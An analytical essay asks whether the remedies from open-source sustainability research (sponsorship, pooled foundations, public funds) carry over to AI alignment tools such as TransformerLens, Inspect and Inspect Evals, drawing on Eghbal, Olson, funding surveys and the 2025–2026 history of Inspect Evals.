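# Limits of the open-source sustainability analogy for AI alignment research tools

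## Open-source sustainability and the argument borrowed from it

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, use, change and share without paying. Open-source sustainability is a project's ability to keep its maintainers, funding and staff over the years, and the phrase also refers to research on that subject. The research began with the observation that banks, hospitals and phone makers were relying on code that one or two people maintained for little or no pay, and that few of the firms using it knew this.

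Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend and to detect when they do not, also share software. This includes libraries for examining the inside of a neural network, programs that test AI models, and services that host models for others to study. Researchers build their experiments on these alignment tools, also called alignment research infrastructure. People who worry that the tools get too little maintenance often borrow the diagnosis and remedies from research on open-source software. Whether these apply to alignment tools depends on how the open-source problem arises and what has relieved it.

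### Why popular software runs short of maintainers

Open-source software is distinguished by its licence, which always lets the public use, modify and redistribute the code. In *Roads and Bridges* (2016), a report for the Ford Foundation, Nadia Eghbal compared open code to a car whose hood anyone can lift. Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, began campaigning for these freedoms on moral grounds in the 1980s, using the term "free software". The term "open source" dates from a 1998 meeting in Palo Alto, where a group of technologists wanted to make the practical case to a wider audience. Businesses came to accept open source, largely because sharing code was cheaper than writing everything themselves.

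A maintainer reviews the changes that others propose, fixes faults and decides a project's direction. A library may take a few months to write, but it needs maintenance for as long as anyone uses it. The work tends to grow with the number of users, since each of them can report a bug or ask for a feature. The maintainer's income does not grow with it, because an open-source licence gives no right to charge for use.

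Free-riding, or using a shared good without contributing to its cost, follows almost automatically. In an invented example, a library needs $200,000 a year of a skilled programmer's time, and a thousand companies each save $5,000 a year by using it. Together they save $5 million. A company that paid the whole bill would be $195,000 worse off, while one that paid nothing would keep its $5,000 as long as somebody else paid. So each company waits for the others to pay. Eghbal warned of a tragedy of the commons. The phrase fits only in part, because users don't use up code the way herds use up a pasture, although they can exhaust the maintainer's time and patience.

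The subject became famous through OpenSSL, a free set of encryption tools that a group of security experts began in 1998. By 2014 two-thirds of web servers used it to protect passwords and card numbers in transit. Eghbal told its story through Steve Marquess, a consultant to the US Department of Defense, who had assumed that a large, well-funded team maintained it. He discovered that one contributor, Stephen Henson, was working on it full time for a fifth of Marquess's salary. Marquess set up a foundation to bring in contracts, but donations to it never passed $2,000 in a year and gross revenue never reached $1 million. Much of the revenue went on security testing and servers, leaving enough to employ only Henson.

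In April 2014 an engineer at Google found a serious flaw in OpenSSL's code, as did an engineer at the Finnish company Codenomicon two days later. The flaw, which became known as Heartbleed, had been there for at least two years and let attackers read secret data from vulnerable servers. The first appeal afterwards raised about $9,000 from some 200 donors. Companies then gave much more, including $160,000 from the Chinese phone maker Smartisan, and OpenSSL could eventually pay four full-time staff for three years. Halfway through that period, Marquess did not know what would come next. The contract work that had sustained the project had dried up because the team no longer had time for it.

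*Open Source Project Health* (2020), an article in a magazine of the computing association USENIX, points out that the gap between OpenSSL's enormous use and its tiny team was a warning sign even before the flaw was discovered. OpenSSL is an example of the standard diagnosis, which is that software used by millions of people depends on a few underpaid individuals, and the users do not notice until something breaks.

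Eghbal's title also gave the field the metaphor of physical infrastructure. Anyone may drive on a public road, businesses depend on it, and somebody has to maintain it. US federal, state and local governments spent $416 billion on infrastructure in 2014, more than half of it on operations and upkeep. Digital infrastructure had no comparable funding. By 2019, according to Increment's *The city guide to open source* (2019), physical infrastructure had become the preferred metaphor for open-source sustainability.

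Comparing open-source code to roads and bridges misleads in ways that matter later, and Eghbal described several of them herself. Code, unlike a road, does not wear out with use. A library that ran last year stops running because the language, the operating system or another library has changed, or needs fixing because somebody has found a security hole in it. Money for maintenance therefore pays for the attention of people who know that particular code, and others cannot easily take over from them. A government also decides to build a bridge, pays for it and can count on the traffic, whereas a developer publishes a programming library that nobody commissioned and that may or may not catch on. New York opened the Brooklyn Bridge in 1883 and did no major renovation until 2010, while a popular programming framework may hold its place for only a few years. Eghbal noted that some projects are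 supposed to decline when something better comes along. Code has no equivalent of a highways department, and there is no agreed list of the code that such a department should maintain.

### What the software is worth, and who already pays

Economists have tried to measure the gap between what society gets from open source and what it costs. The best-known attempt is *The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School, which the Linux Foundation sponsored. It estimates that rewriting the most widely used open-source packages once would cost $4.15 billion, but that the cost would be $8.8 trillion if every company that uses them had to write its own copy.

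Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, explains how the economists calculated these figures. They estimated the labour cost of writing each package with COCOMO II, an established formula for the effort needed to write a program of a given size. Those costs add up to $4.15 billion. Multiplying each package's cost by the number of companies using it, then adding the results, gives $8.8 trillion. Companies spent $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, so the total without open source would be $12.2 trillion, which yields the headline claim that firms would have to spend about 3.5 times as much as they do.

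*The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024) uses data from Census II, which tracks open-source packages inside companies' products, and BuiltWith, which scans nearly nine million websites. The larger estimate varies with the assumptions behind it, from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion according to the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions*.

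The second figure is thus the first multiplied by a count of users, roughly 2,100. This is in effect the average number of companies using a package, weighted by what the package cost to write. By the same method, a tool that cost $1 million to write and had 40 users would be worth $40 million. That is a good return, but the open-source estimate reaches trillions because the packages have so many users.

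Whitacre, who was working for the software company Sentry and trying to get maintainers paid, accepted the $4.15 billion and rejected the rest. He argued that a company that lost its open-source software would buy a replacement rather than write its own version of everything, because some other firm would see the opportunity and sell one. The economists had also estimated that scenario in an appendix, at $177 million. By that estimate, companies without open source would spend almost exactly what they spend now.

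His objection to the $8.8 trillion is strong. The $177 million is odd too, because it is less than a twentieth of what it would cost to write the same software once, and it is hard to believe that the software is worth so little to its users. Neither number is conclusive, but the diagnosis requires only the weaker claim that users get far more from the software than its maintainers receive, and OpenSSL alone illustrates that well enough. The study's finding on concentration is more useful here. According to The Decoder's *Study*, a news report on the paper, 5% of developers produced 96% of the value.

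For the *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report*, Boysel, Nagle and colleagues (2024) surveyed organisations about what they contribute to open source. The survey ran from June to October 2024 and was done for GitHub, the Linux Foundation and Harvard. Of the 501 responses, 159 had enough information to value a contribution in dollars. Those 159 organisations contributed $1.7 billion a year, 86% of it as their employees' working time. The median contributor gave $345,600 in labour, equal to four full-time developers, and the median donor gave $175,000 in money.

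To value labour, Boysel and colleagues multiplied the number of employees who work on open source by the share of their time spent on it, then by 1,920 working hours a year and a wage of $45 an hour. To extend the survey results worldwide, they matched public contributions on GitHub, the main site where developers host code, to employers through the contributors' email addresses. They counted 21,399 organisations that made at least five contributions a year. They then resampled the survey answers many times in proportions that matched the GitHub record, so that large contributors would not dominate. This produced the widely quoted estimate that organisations put $7.7 billion a year into open source.

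The $7.7 billion estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable assumptions give anything from $2.9 billion to $10.1 billion, and one respondent accounts for roughly half of the labour value in the sample. The 47 organisations that stated their labour hours reported labour worth $9.1 million in total, while the researchers calculated $1.45 billion from headcounts for another 112. These are different organisations, so the figures do not contradict each other, but the gap suggests that few organisations know how much they contribute. The 86% share describes the $1.7 billion that respondents reported. It cannot safely be applied to the $7.7 billion, because the researchers simply assumed that one organisation in ten gives money as well as labour.

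Even at the low end, though, companies do not leave open source to volunteers. If the central estimate is anywhere near right, they put in more each year than it would cost to rewrite the most widely used packages. The shortage comes from how their contributions are distributed. More respondents said they contribute code to projects they manage themselves (38%) than to outside projects that their products depend on (34%). *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024* (Carter and Woodward, 2024) breaks down $162 million of direct spending: 57% went to contractors, 37% to foundations, projects and communities, and 4%, or about $6.5 million, to maintainers. One survey respondent, whose organisation had built several popular tools, complained that funders "like to pay for new features" but not for basic maintenance.

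### The usual remedies

The remedies that recur in this literature are company sponsorship, staff time, foundations and public funds. Each has worked somewhere, for a fairly specific reason.

Sponsorship ranges from tips to support contracts, and tips achieve little. In November 2015 Gratipay, a tipping site, passed on $1,000 a week to 122 teams, or less than $40 a month each. Crowdfunding works better when the job has a clear end. Andrew Godwin raised £17,952 from 507 backers for database work on Django, a popular framework for building websites. Afterwards he doubted that the method suits ordinary upkeep, because it pays once and the fundraiser has to describe the whole job in advance. Companies have more money, and they will pay for help if faults are expensive for them. Red Hat built a business supporting Linux, the open-source operating system, with revenues of $2 billion a year, though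 Eghbal reported a common view that nobody would repeat it.

Far more support comes as salaries. From 2009 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, paid John Resig to work full time on jQuery, a library that nearly two-thirds of the million busiest websites later used. He produced nine releases in a year and a half and left behind an organisation that could run without him. By the Linux Foundation's count, employers paid for more than 80% of development on the kernel, the core of Linux. Companies fund this work when their own products depend on the code, and they stop when their priorities change. Engine Yard employed maintainers of several important projects in the Ruby programming language, and when it had to cut back, those projects lost their full-time maintainers nearly all at once.

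Foundations support open-source projects in two ways. Some, such as the Apache Software Foundation and the Software Freedom Conservancy, handle a project's legal and administrative affairs but rarely pay anyone to write code. Others pool money from companies. After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation collected pledges of nearly $4 million from thirteen companies, including Amazon Web Services, IBM and Microsoft, to spend on security-related projects over three years. Each company contributed about $100,000 a year on average, a trivial sum for firms of that size. Pooling addresses free-riding directly, because each company can see that the others are paying, but it requires many companies that are rich, exposed to the same risk and aware of it. The foundation behind Django received less than $60,000 a year in donations, although Instagram and Pinterest both used Django.

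When Eghbal was writing, public funds reached open source mostly through universities. Case Western, for example, employed the maintainer of Bash, a standard developer tool, in its IT department. Governments have since begun to pay more directly, as Germany did in 2022 when it set up its Sovereign Tech Fund for the upkeep of open-source components. The reasoning is the same as for any public good. The benefit is spread too widely for anyone to collect a fee, so taxpayers cover the cost.

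Eghbal also warned that money alone will not rescue a struggling project, because projects depend on people's time, including the time of those who review code, write documentation and answer questions. People who borrow her remedies tend to omit this warning. She wanted maintainers to be able to plan three to five years ahead, which assumes that the project will still be worth having by then.

### The tools that alignment researchers share

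The alignment tools in question are of a few kinds:

- Interpretability libraries are software for reading and changing the internal computations of a neural network. TransformerLens, which does this for language models, is a well-known example.
- Evaluation frameworks run evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect is one such framework, Inspect Evals is a shared collection of tests written for it, and Petri, which Anthropic released, uses one AI model to probe the behaviour of another.
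- Hosted model access means that somebody else runs the model and researchers work on it remotely. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service based at Northeastern University in the United States, offers this for large models that would overwhelm an ordinary laboratory's computers.

From a distance this looks like familiar territory. The code is mostly on GitHub under standard licences, a handful of people look after each project, and a researcher who gets the benefit has no particular reason to contribute. The borrowed argument moves from that resemblance to a recommendation. People seldom spell out the steps, but it needs at least five premises:

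1. The tools have many users. Upkeep by one person then helps a large number of others, and some of the users will turn into contributors.
2. Maintenance preserves lasting value, so that a tool in good repair today will still be worth using some years from now.
3. Anyone can run the software. A volunteer with an ordinary computer can reproduce a fault, fix it and check the fix.
4. Publishing it is safe. More readers means more people who spot mistakes, and nobody comes to harm because the code is public.
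5. Many companies benefit and can pay, which is what makes sponsorship, staff time and pooled funds available at all.

If these hold, the same remedies will work. OpenSSL fits the list fairly well. Two-thirds of web servers used it, it was sixteen years old when Heartbleed was disclosed, and programmers anywhere could run it. Its developers could publish every line of code, even though banks and weapons systems relied on it. After Heartbleed, large companies that depended on it could fund it.

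Most open-source projects fit the list much less well. Many small libraries have few users and no prospect of a sponsor, and nobody offers them as a model. The remedies gained their reputation from OpenSSL, jQuery and the Linux kernel, so the argument works only if alignment tools resemble those projects. Showing that the tools resemble the average GitHub project would be easy, but it would give no reason to expect funding.

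### Which differences count

Listing differences between OpenSSL and TransformerLens is not enough to reject the analogy, because any two things differ in countless ways. OpenSSL is written largely in C and protects card numbers, while TransformerLens is written in Python and helps researchers study language models, but neither difference has any obvious bearing on whether a pooled fund would work. Rejecting an analogy requires a rule for telling which differences weaken it, and philosophers of science have supplied a workable one.

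In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), Mary Hesse distinguished two sorts of relation in an analogy. Horizontal relations are the likenesses between the familiar case and the new one. Vertical relations connect the features within each case, typically as cause and effect. Her best-known example compares the molecules of a gas to billiard balls. Billiard balls have colours and molecules do not, but this difference doesn't weaken the analogy, because the physicist wants to explain gas pressure by how moving balls push on what they hit, and colour plays no part in that. The analogy would fail if molecules turned out not to move, because their motion produces the push.

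Paul Bartha, in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), turned this into something closer to a procedure. The person who draws the analogy must first state how the features it starts from are connected to the result in the familiar case. There must be some reason to think that a similar connection could hold in the new case, and no feature essential to the connection may be missing there. A difference between the cases therefore weakens the analogy only if it affects what produced the result, which here is a working remedy.

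The test also excludes many similarities. Both kinds of project are hosted on GitHub, use permissive licences and have tired maintainers. The maintainers' tiredness is part of the problem and played no part in the remedy, and permissive licences contribute to the funding problem by allowing free use. These similarities make the comparison feel close but add almost nothing to the case for any particular remedy.

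The comparison also has to be made separately for each remedy. A pooled fund like the Linux Foundation's works because many companies bear the same risk, so it fails if there is a shortage of paying companies. The same shortage does much less damage to a public grant, which doesn't depend on users' ability to pay. Restrictions on publication would hamper volunteers who need to see the code, but would hardly affect a company whose own staff maintain it privately.

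A difference that does affect the mechanism need not make the problem worse. If the invented library from earlier, which costs $200,000 a year, had three user organisations instead of a thousand, and each gained $300,000 a year from it, the total benefit would fall from $5 million to $900,000. By the economists' multiplication, the library would look far less valuable. Yet any one of the three could pay the entire bill and still come out $100,000 ahead. Each may still hope that another will pay, but three organisations can settle that in a meeting. With so few users, the free-riding that the standard remedies address may not be the main obstacle.

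## Few users, most of them specialists

The borrowed argument starts from the premise that alignment tools have many users. Eghbal later supplied a good way of testing it. In *Working in Public* (2020), which came out four years after *Roads and Bridges*, she sorted open-source projects by how fast their users multiply and how fast their contributors do. That gives four types:

- A federation gains users and contributors together. Her example is the programming language Rust, which has so many people proposing changes that it needs formal procedures for deciding among them.
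- A stadium gains users much faster than contributors, so a few maintainers work in front of a large crowd. Babel, which converts new JavaScript code into a form that older browsers can run, is a stadium.
- A club gains contributors but few outside users, because the people who use the software are largely the people who write it. Astropy, a library that astronomers write for astronomers, is a club.
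- A toy gains neither. Eghbal's example is ssh-chat, one programmer's side project for chatting over an encrypted connection.

The standard diagnosis of open-source sustainability problems describes projects with many users and few maintainers. OpenSSL, for example, ran on two-thirds of web servers and had one full-time contributor. Having so many users explains why the maintainer is overwhelmed. It is also why people expect a remedy to work, since that many users must include companies with money. The maintainer of a tool with few users, most of them specialists, gets fewer bug reports but also has far fewer people to ask for funding.

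### What the counts show

Nobody publishes a count of the people who use alignment tools. The usual substitutes are stars, downloads and dependent repositories, and each measures something slightly different from use.

A GitHub star is a bookmark that takes one click and stays until the person removes it, so a star count includes people who looked at a tool once in 2024 and never installed it. A download count records how often computers fetched a package. Many teams run automated tests that reinstall every package whenever someone changes the code, so one busy laboratory can generate thousands of downloads while another, which keeps an internal copy, generates one. Dependent repositories, which are public projects whose code requires the tool, are better evidence of use, but they leave out private code, where government institutes and AI companies do much of their testing.

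GitHub also counts forks, which are copies of a project that people normally make before proposing a change. The number of forks per hundred stars is therefore a crude sign of how many of the people who starred a project mean to work on its code. The figures below come from sites that copy GitHub's public records: Ecosyste.ms for Inspect, Good First Issue's *UKGovernmentBEIS/inspect_evals* for Inspect Evals, Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories* for NDIF's two projects, and Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub topics* for pyvene, an interpretability library from Stanford. Researchers send experiments to NDIF through the NNsight library.

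| Tool | Stars | Forks | Forks per 100 stars | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 1,281 | 286 | 22 | undated | Ecosyste.ms |
| Inspect Evals | 307 | 208 | 68 | December 2025 | Good First Issue |
| NNsight | 951 | 91 | 10 | May 2026 or later | Good First Issue |
| NDIF server | 45 | 17 | 38 | May 2026 or later | Good First Issue |
| pyvene | 758 | 82 | 11 | about mid-2025 | Ecosyste.ms |

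These numbers are growing but still small. Inspect had 596 stars in October 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, and 1,459 in a later, undated count on SourcePulse's *inspect_ai by UKGovernmentBEIS*. SourcePulse ranks Inspect in the top 28% of the projects it follows. SourcePulse's *inspect_evals by UKGovernmentBEIS* puts the companion collection, which then had 347 stars, in the top 80%, near the bottom fifth.

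A supporter of a funding appeal for TransformerLens on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, reported that over 500 public repositories relied on the library. These included some from Meta, METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own) and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Callum McDougall called the library invaluable to the creation of ARENA, a training course for alignment engineers, so some of the 500 are probably course exercises.

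The counts fit Eghbal's types only roughly, because she sorted projects by growth and the counts mostly measure size. Inspect Evals looks most like a club, with two forks for every three stars. TransformerLens is closer to a small stadium, with hundreds of dependent projects and very few regular maintainers. NNsight and pyvene have the low fork counts expected of a stadium. The counts can also be very misleading. Researchers use the NDIF server remotely and don't need to visit its code, so its 45 stars don't indicate how many people depend on it.

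Ecosyste.ms listed 64 projects labelled "mechanistic interpretability", the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Only four had more than 100 stars, and one of those was a reading list. Nineteen had none. The list undercounts successful tools because developers choose their own labels, and TransformerLens and NNsight are both missing. But most of the listed projects are code written for a single paper or a student project, and nobody would expect strangers to maintain them.

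None of the tools has nearly as many users as OpenSSL or jQuery, and errors in the counts could not explain a gap this large. The counts do not show who the users are, since a student who runs one exercise and a government team that tests a model before its release each add at most one star.

### What one salary requires

Suppose a maintainer costs $120,000 a year, one user in a thousand donates, and each donor gives $50 a year. The project then needs 2.4 million users to pay one salary. A very widely used open-source project might reach that number, but a specialist tool with 3,000 users would, at the same rate, have three donors and an income of $150 a year.

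The project will not raise a $120,000 salary from its 3,000 users, because every one of them, including the students, would have to give $40 for something they can have free. But if six institutions account for most of the serious use, they could cover the salary with $20,000 each. That is much less than organisations already give to open source. In the 2024 survey by Boysel and colleagues, the median financial donor gave $175,000.

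A small audience rules out tips and crowdfunding, but it might also make them unnecessary. The maintainer needs only six conversations to find funding, whereas OpenSSL didn't attract substantial funding until the Heartbleed security disaster.

### Olson on small groups

The economist Mancur Olson worked out the theory behind this hope in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He asked when people who share an interest will pay for a good that all of them can enjoy whether or not they pay. He concluded that this depends largely on the size of the group and how unequally its members benefit.

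Let *V* be the value of the good to the whole group, *C* its cost, and *F* the share of the value that goes to one member. That member gains from buying the good alone, with no help from anyone, whenever

*F* × *V* > *C*, or equivalently *F* > *C* / *V*.

The invented $200,000 library fits the formula with many users and with few. With a thousand user companies, *C* / *V* was 0.04 and each company's share was 0.001, so none would pay. With three organisations, *C* / *V* was about 0.22 and each had a share of 0.33, so any of them would. Olson called a group with at least one such member "privileged". He called a group "intermediate" if no member would pay for everything but there are few enough members for each to notice who is contributing. An intermediate group may or may not succeed, and it has to organise to do so.

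People who cite Olson for the advantages of small groups often leave out his finding that even a privileged group usually buys too little. Maintenance can be bought in varying amounts, and a member who pays alone keeps buying until the last pound spent returns only a pound to that member. A member that receives a third of the total benefit therefore stops when another pound would still be worth three pounds to the group. The largest beneficiary also pays a disproportionate share of the cost, while smaller ones benefit from what it buys. Olson described this as a tendency for the small to exploit the great.

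For alignment tools, the theory predicts that one big user will pay for some maintenance, that the others will pay little, and that the total will be less than the users collectively want. This is close to what happened to Inspect Evals.

### Inspect Evals in 2025

Inspect Evals has a separate team from Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched Inspect Evals in November 2024 with the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, and Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that became its manager.

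*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes a repository created so that published tests would no longer depend on the code in which researchers first released them. After eight months, it held more than 70 tests. To add one, an engineer rewrites it for Inspect, runs a leading model on part of it and compares the score with the original result. If the two differ by more than 5%, somebody has to find out why. This happens fairly often, because the original researchers tend not to publish exact settings. Full runs are expensive, so contributors often check a random sample that costs at most $100 or covers 10–20% of the data, which can miss rare faults. When a test's code changes, the team has to repeat its manual checks.

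By September 2025 the collection had over 90 tests, and its users included UK AISI, METR, the American research organisation RAND and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). That month Arcadia published an unusually detailed funding appeal on Manifund. It expected £53,000 from UK AISI for September to November. It had asked for enough to raise its capacity from 1.5 full-time staff to 3.0, but budget constraints at UK AISI and a new requirement to pay 20% value-added tax out of the contract had cut capacity to 1.2.

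Arcadia had promised contributors that it would respond to bug reports and newly proposed changes within three days, and to follow-ups on those changes within 24 hours. It calculated from past records that meeting these targets more than 80% of the time took at least 68 hours of engineers' time, evidently per week, and it was on course to have fewer than 45. The 68 hours did not allow for growing demand or for occasional urgent requests from prominent users, which needed an answer within about a day.

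The 68 hours are the applicant's own estimate, and a fundraising appeal is bound to stress the shortage. Some of the contributors' statements in the appeal are very positive. Jay Chooi, from a student AI safety group at Harvard, wrote that reviews usually came within 24 hours. But Arcadia had set its targets after complaints about slow replies, and these contributors were describing the team before the cut affected it. Arcadia had also been paying some contractors out of its own budget, which suggests that the earlier contracts had not covered the full cost either.

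It asked for $50,000 in bridge funding, which would bring the quarter's budget to £90,000 and pay for about three full-time staff. The money came from regrantors, people Manifund gives a budget for making grants. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave $10,000 and wrote that a large funder should be giving the project hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the last $20,000 and agreed that a larger funder should take it on in the longer term.

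At £90,000 a quarter, the full team would cost £360,000 a year, or nearly $490,000 at the exchange rate implied by the appeal. By the donation arithmetic above, raising that would take 9.7 million users if one in a thousand gave. Split among six institutions, it would be about $81,000 each.

### Why the users did not close the gap

Inspect Evals had the kind of audience that Olson's small-group argument relies on. Its main users were few, Arcadia knew them by name, and they were not poor by open-source standards. In September it received detailed feedback from six UK AISI staff and two from US CAISI. One of the UK staff, Joe Skinner, called the collection core to his work. Yet UK AISI paid £53,000 of the £90,000 needed for the quarter, and the appeal mentions no payment from US CAISI, METR or RAND.

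The extra £37,000 may well have been worth spending. If six organisations would each have gained, to invent a figure, £10,000 from better maintenance over those three months, their combined gain would have been £60,000. But none of them would have paid £37,000 alone for a benefit of £10,000. They would have been what Olson calls an intermediate group, in which somebody has to propose how to split the cost and get the others to accept it.

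Agreement among the six is harder to get than one would expect from so small a group. The users were government bodies in two countries, nonprofits that themselves need grants, and individual researchers. The people who wrote in praise of the collection were technical staff, who generally do not control their employers' budgets, and a US agency would have needed a reason that served American interests to add money to a British contract. Each user could also check the tests privately. Arcadia reported that users did not fully trust the tests, so they were running their own quality checks and duplicating one another's work. This is a wasteful way to maintain the tests, but each team can do it without anyone's permission.

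The small number of users helped the maintainers find money quickly, but it did not get the users to pay for the software. Olson's defenders could answer that the gap did close. A handful of people who knew the field noticed a shortage and filled it, without a crowdfunding campaign or a disaster like Heartbleed. Hobbhahn's own organisation had publicly adopted Inspect, so a user of the software did, in a sense, contribute. But he paid from a regranting budget, and neither he nor Nanda thought the project should be funded this way in the long run.

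UK AISI's own behaviour fits Olson's theory better. It developed Inspect itself because its own testing relies on the framework, but it contracted out the collection of tests and paid part of what the contractor asked. Under Olson's theory, an organisation with a large private stake should act this way. As a result, the framework is well supported, while funding for the collection depends on one contract after another.

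### Expert users as contributors

A small group of specialist users can also support its tools with labour. Nearly every user of an interpretability library or a test collection writes code, and many could repair what they use, whereas hardly anyone whose card number OpenSSL protected could have fixed OpenSSL. Organisations already give far more to open source in staff time than in money. If they did the same for alignment research tools, a shortage of money might matter less.

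The Inspect framework shows that this can work. UK AISI reported in November 2024 that more than 50 people had contributed within about six months of the framework's public release, including staff of other AI safety institutes, AI companies and safety research organisations. Apollo Research explained in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it had found it painful to rewrite its tests for whatever framework a partner used, and that it preferred to put effort into one shared implementation rather than develop its own in parallel. An improvement to the framework helps everyone who runs tests on it, including its contributor.

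Inspect Evals, a collection of tests, is in effect a hundred or more small programs, each with its own data, scoring rules and faults, and a given contributor usually cares about one or two of them. In ordinary open source, maintenance work tends to grow with the number of users. In a collection of tests it also grows with the number of tests, so each new test adds work for everyone who maintains the collection, even if it brings no new users.

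Reviewing also takes skilled time. To keep up with new publications, Abbas and colleagues organised volunteers into five-week cohorts, each with a technical project manager leading five to ten engineers. The volunteers spent a week learning the system and wrote a plan, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed. They then built the test in pairs, checked each other's work, and submitted it with a report of its results. The scheme produced tests, but Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had to pay for the coordination, and UK AISI paid for development and maintenance. In its appeal two months later, Arcadia named reviews of contributors' code as a main reason the maintenance load was rising.

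Eghbal anticipated this in general terms. She called contributions "extractive" when reviewing them takes more of a maintainer's effort than they are worth to the project. The remedy she associated with the problem was to limit demands on maintainers' attention, which is nearly the opposite of inviting more people to take part.

The most capable contributors can least afford to work unpaid. Anthony Duong, who maintains several interpretability tools, raised money through Manifund to contribute to Inspect full time. In his proposal, *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, he estimated that he would give up about $15,000 a month in industry pay. He worked on it for seven months instead of the planned two. The project benefited, but his work needed its own fundraising appeal. At that rate, four months of a similar contributor's time would cost $60,000, more than the whole bridge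 grant.

Even paid contributors may prefer writing new tests to maintaining old ones. A new test is a defined task with an author's name on it, and Duong worried, among other things, about failing to add many tests and build his career. Upgrading somebody else's test so that it gives the same answer as last month does neither. The respondent to the 2024 funding survey complained that funders pay for new features and neglect basic maintenance, and volunteers also favor new features over maintenance.

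### What changed in 2026

The collection grew to what UK AISI described as more than 200 ready-made tests. Before the changes of 2026 were complete, Jay Bailey, the collection's technical lead, wrote in an online comment that the team was restructuring and that he could not tell how it would turn out. On 8 May 2026, the maintainers stopped accepting code for new tests because, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, keeping up the quality and compatibility of so many in one package "was not sustainable".

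Inspect Evals replaced submissions with a register. An author keeps the test in their own repository and sends Inspect Evals a short file that points to one fixed version of it. Automated checks confirm that the version exists and that the entry is not a duplicate. For new entries, an AI model also reviews whether the test can run and whether the code does anything dangerous, such as stealing passwords. The old quality guidelines became advisory. Under the register's rules, Inspect Evals planned to publish how well each test follows the guidelines and let users decide how much that matters.

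At first, Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* still invited outsiders to fix bugs in existing tests. It encouraged them to use AI coding agents, provided that a human reviewed and tested the result before submitting it. The maintainers also asked contributors to answer human reviewers in their own words, because they did not want to talk to an unlabelled AI. By the release of UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) on 25 September, the team accepted code changes only from contributors it had approved in advance. It asked everyone else to report faults and upload the records of the failed run. The release notice also named a new maintainer, Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks.

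The maintainers' published explanation in May was about workload. Coding agents probably worsened the imbalance, because they make plausible repairs quick to write but do little to shorten the time it takes to check them carefully, though the maintainers did not give this as their reason. The project is a club with more willing programmers per user than almost any stadium, and it no longer accepts contributions from most of them.

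The maintainers borrowed the idea of a register from mainstream open source. They cited Helm charts, a collection of recipes for installing server software that had also outgrown a single repository, and similar registers for Terraform and Docker. This part of the analogy transferred well. It didn't require many users or wealthy ones, because the register reduced the work instead of raising money for it.

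It also shifted work back to the teams that use the tests. Arcadia had justified the collection in 2025 by pointing out that without it, researchers would have to run unmaintained code from individual repositories. A registered test is kept in an individual repository. Its entry guarantees that users get the version its author vouched for, but if the author has since moved to another project, users will keep getting that version, and each team will have to check it.

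## How quickly alignment tools go out of date

The second premise of the borrowed argument is that maintenance preserves lasting value. A tool can decay in two ways. It loses compatibility when it stops running correctly because software it depends on has changed. It loses relevance when it still runs but no longer fits the models or questions that researchers study. Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction in *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*, observing that scientific software needs specialised upkeep to stay compatible and scientifically relevant.

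A researcher who stores a copy of a tool together with the exact versions of everything it uses can repeat a 2023 experiment on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for as long as some computer can run the stored copy. This deals with loss of compatibility, but the stored copy can't load a model released last month if the model's architecture is new, and maintaining the old code won't add support for it.

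OpenSSL needed ongoing updates because attackers kept looking for holes in it, but its purpose was the same in 2014 as in 1998. Other open-source software, such as programming frameworks, can lose relevance within a few years, so the premise holds even if tools lose some of their value over time. It fails if a tool's value falls so quickly that upkeep soon costs more than the tool is worth.

### How TransformerLens keeps up with new models

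A language model converts text into numbers and passes them through a stack of similar blocks. In most models, each block has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier words, and a small network, which works on each word separately. TransformerLens places hook points between these parts, where a researcher's code can copy or change the numbers before the model continues.

Companies that release open-weight models arrange and name the parts of their models in different ways. Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens handled these differences by mapping every supported architecture into one general implementation of a language model, called HookedTransformer. A researcher could then write an experiment for one model and run it on another with hardly any changes.

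Jonah Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, called adding new models the "single biggest pain point" of earlier versions of the library. Rewriting each new architecture took a lot of work. Most researchers get open-weight models and the code that runs them from the company Hugging Face, and any difference between that code and the rewritten version might be a hidden bug. Support for new models fell behind the field, and requests for particular models piled up.

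Mixture-of-experts models were an awkward case for the old design. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only the few that score highest for each piece of text. HookedTransformer rearranged a model's parameters as it loaded them, to make them easier to analyse. In most architectures this changes the model's output only by tiny rounding errors. In a mixture-of-experts model, such an error can cause a different expert to be chosen, which changes the output much more. In *Special Cases*, a page of the TransformerLens documentation, the developers report that when they tested one such model, Mixtral, at reduced numerical precision, the errors in its output scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002, which is higher than usual.

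Version 3.0 came out on 17 April 2026, after more than a year of work. It runs the original Hugging Face code and wraps it in a layer called TransformerBridge. Each architecture needs an adapter, which is code that identifies parts of the original such as the attention component and the part that turns words into numbers. This lets the bridge offer the same hook points for every model. Larson put its coverage at 48 architectures and 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out. Coverage may not have doubled, because a family is not quite the same unit as an architecture. The model count is more informative, since it means one adapter serves nearly 190 models on average.

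Suppose, for illustration, that 24 new architectures appear each year, and that each takes 40 hours to rewrite or 8 hours to support with an adapter. Rewriting them all would take 960 hours, half of a 1,920-hour working year, while adapters would take 192 hours, or about five weeks.

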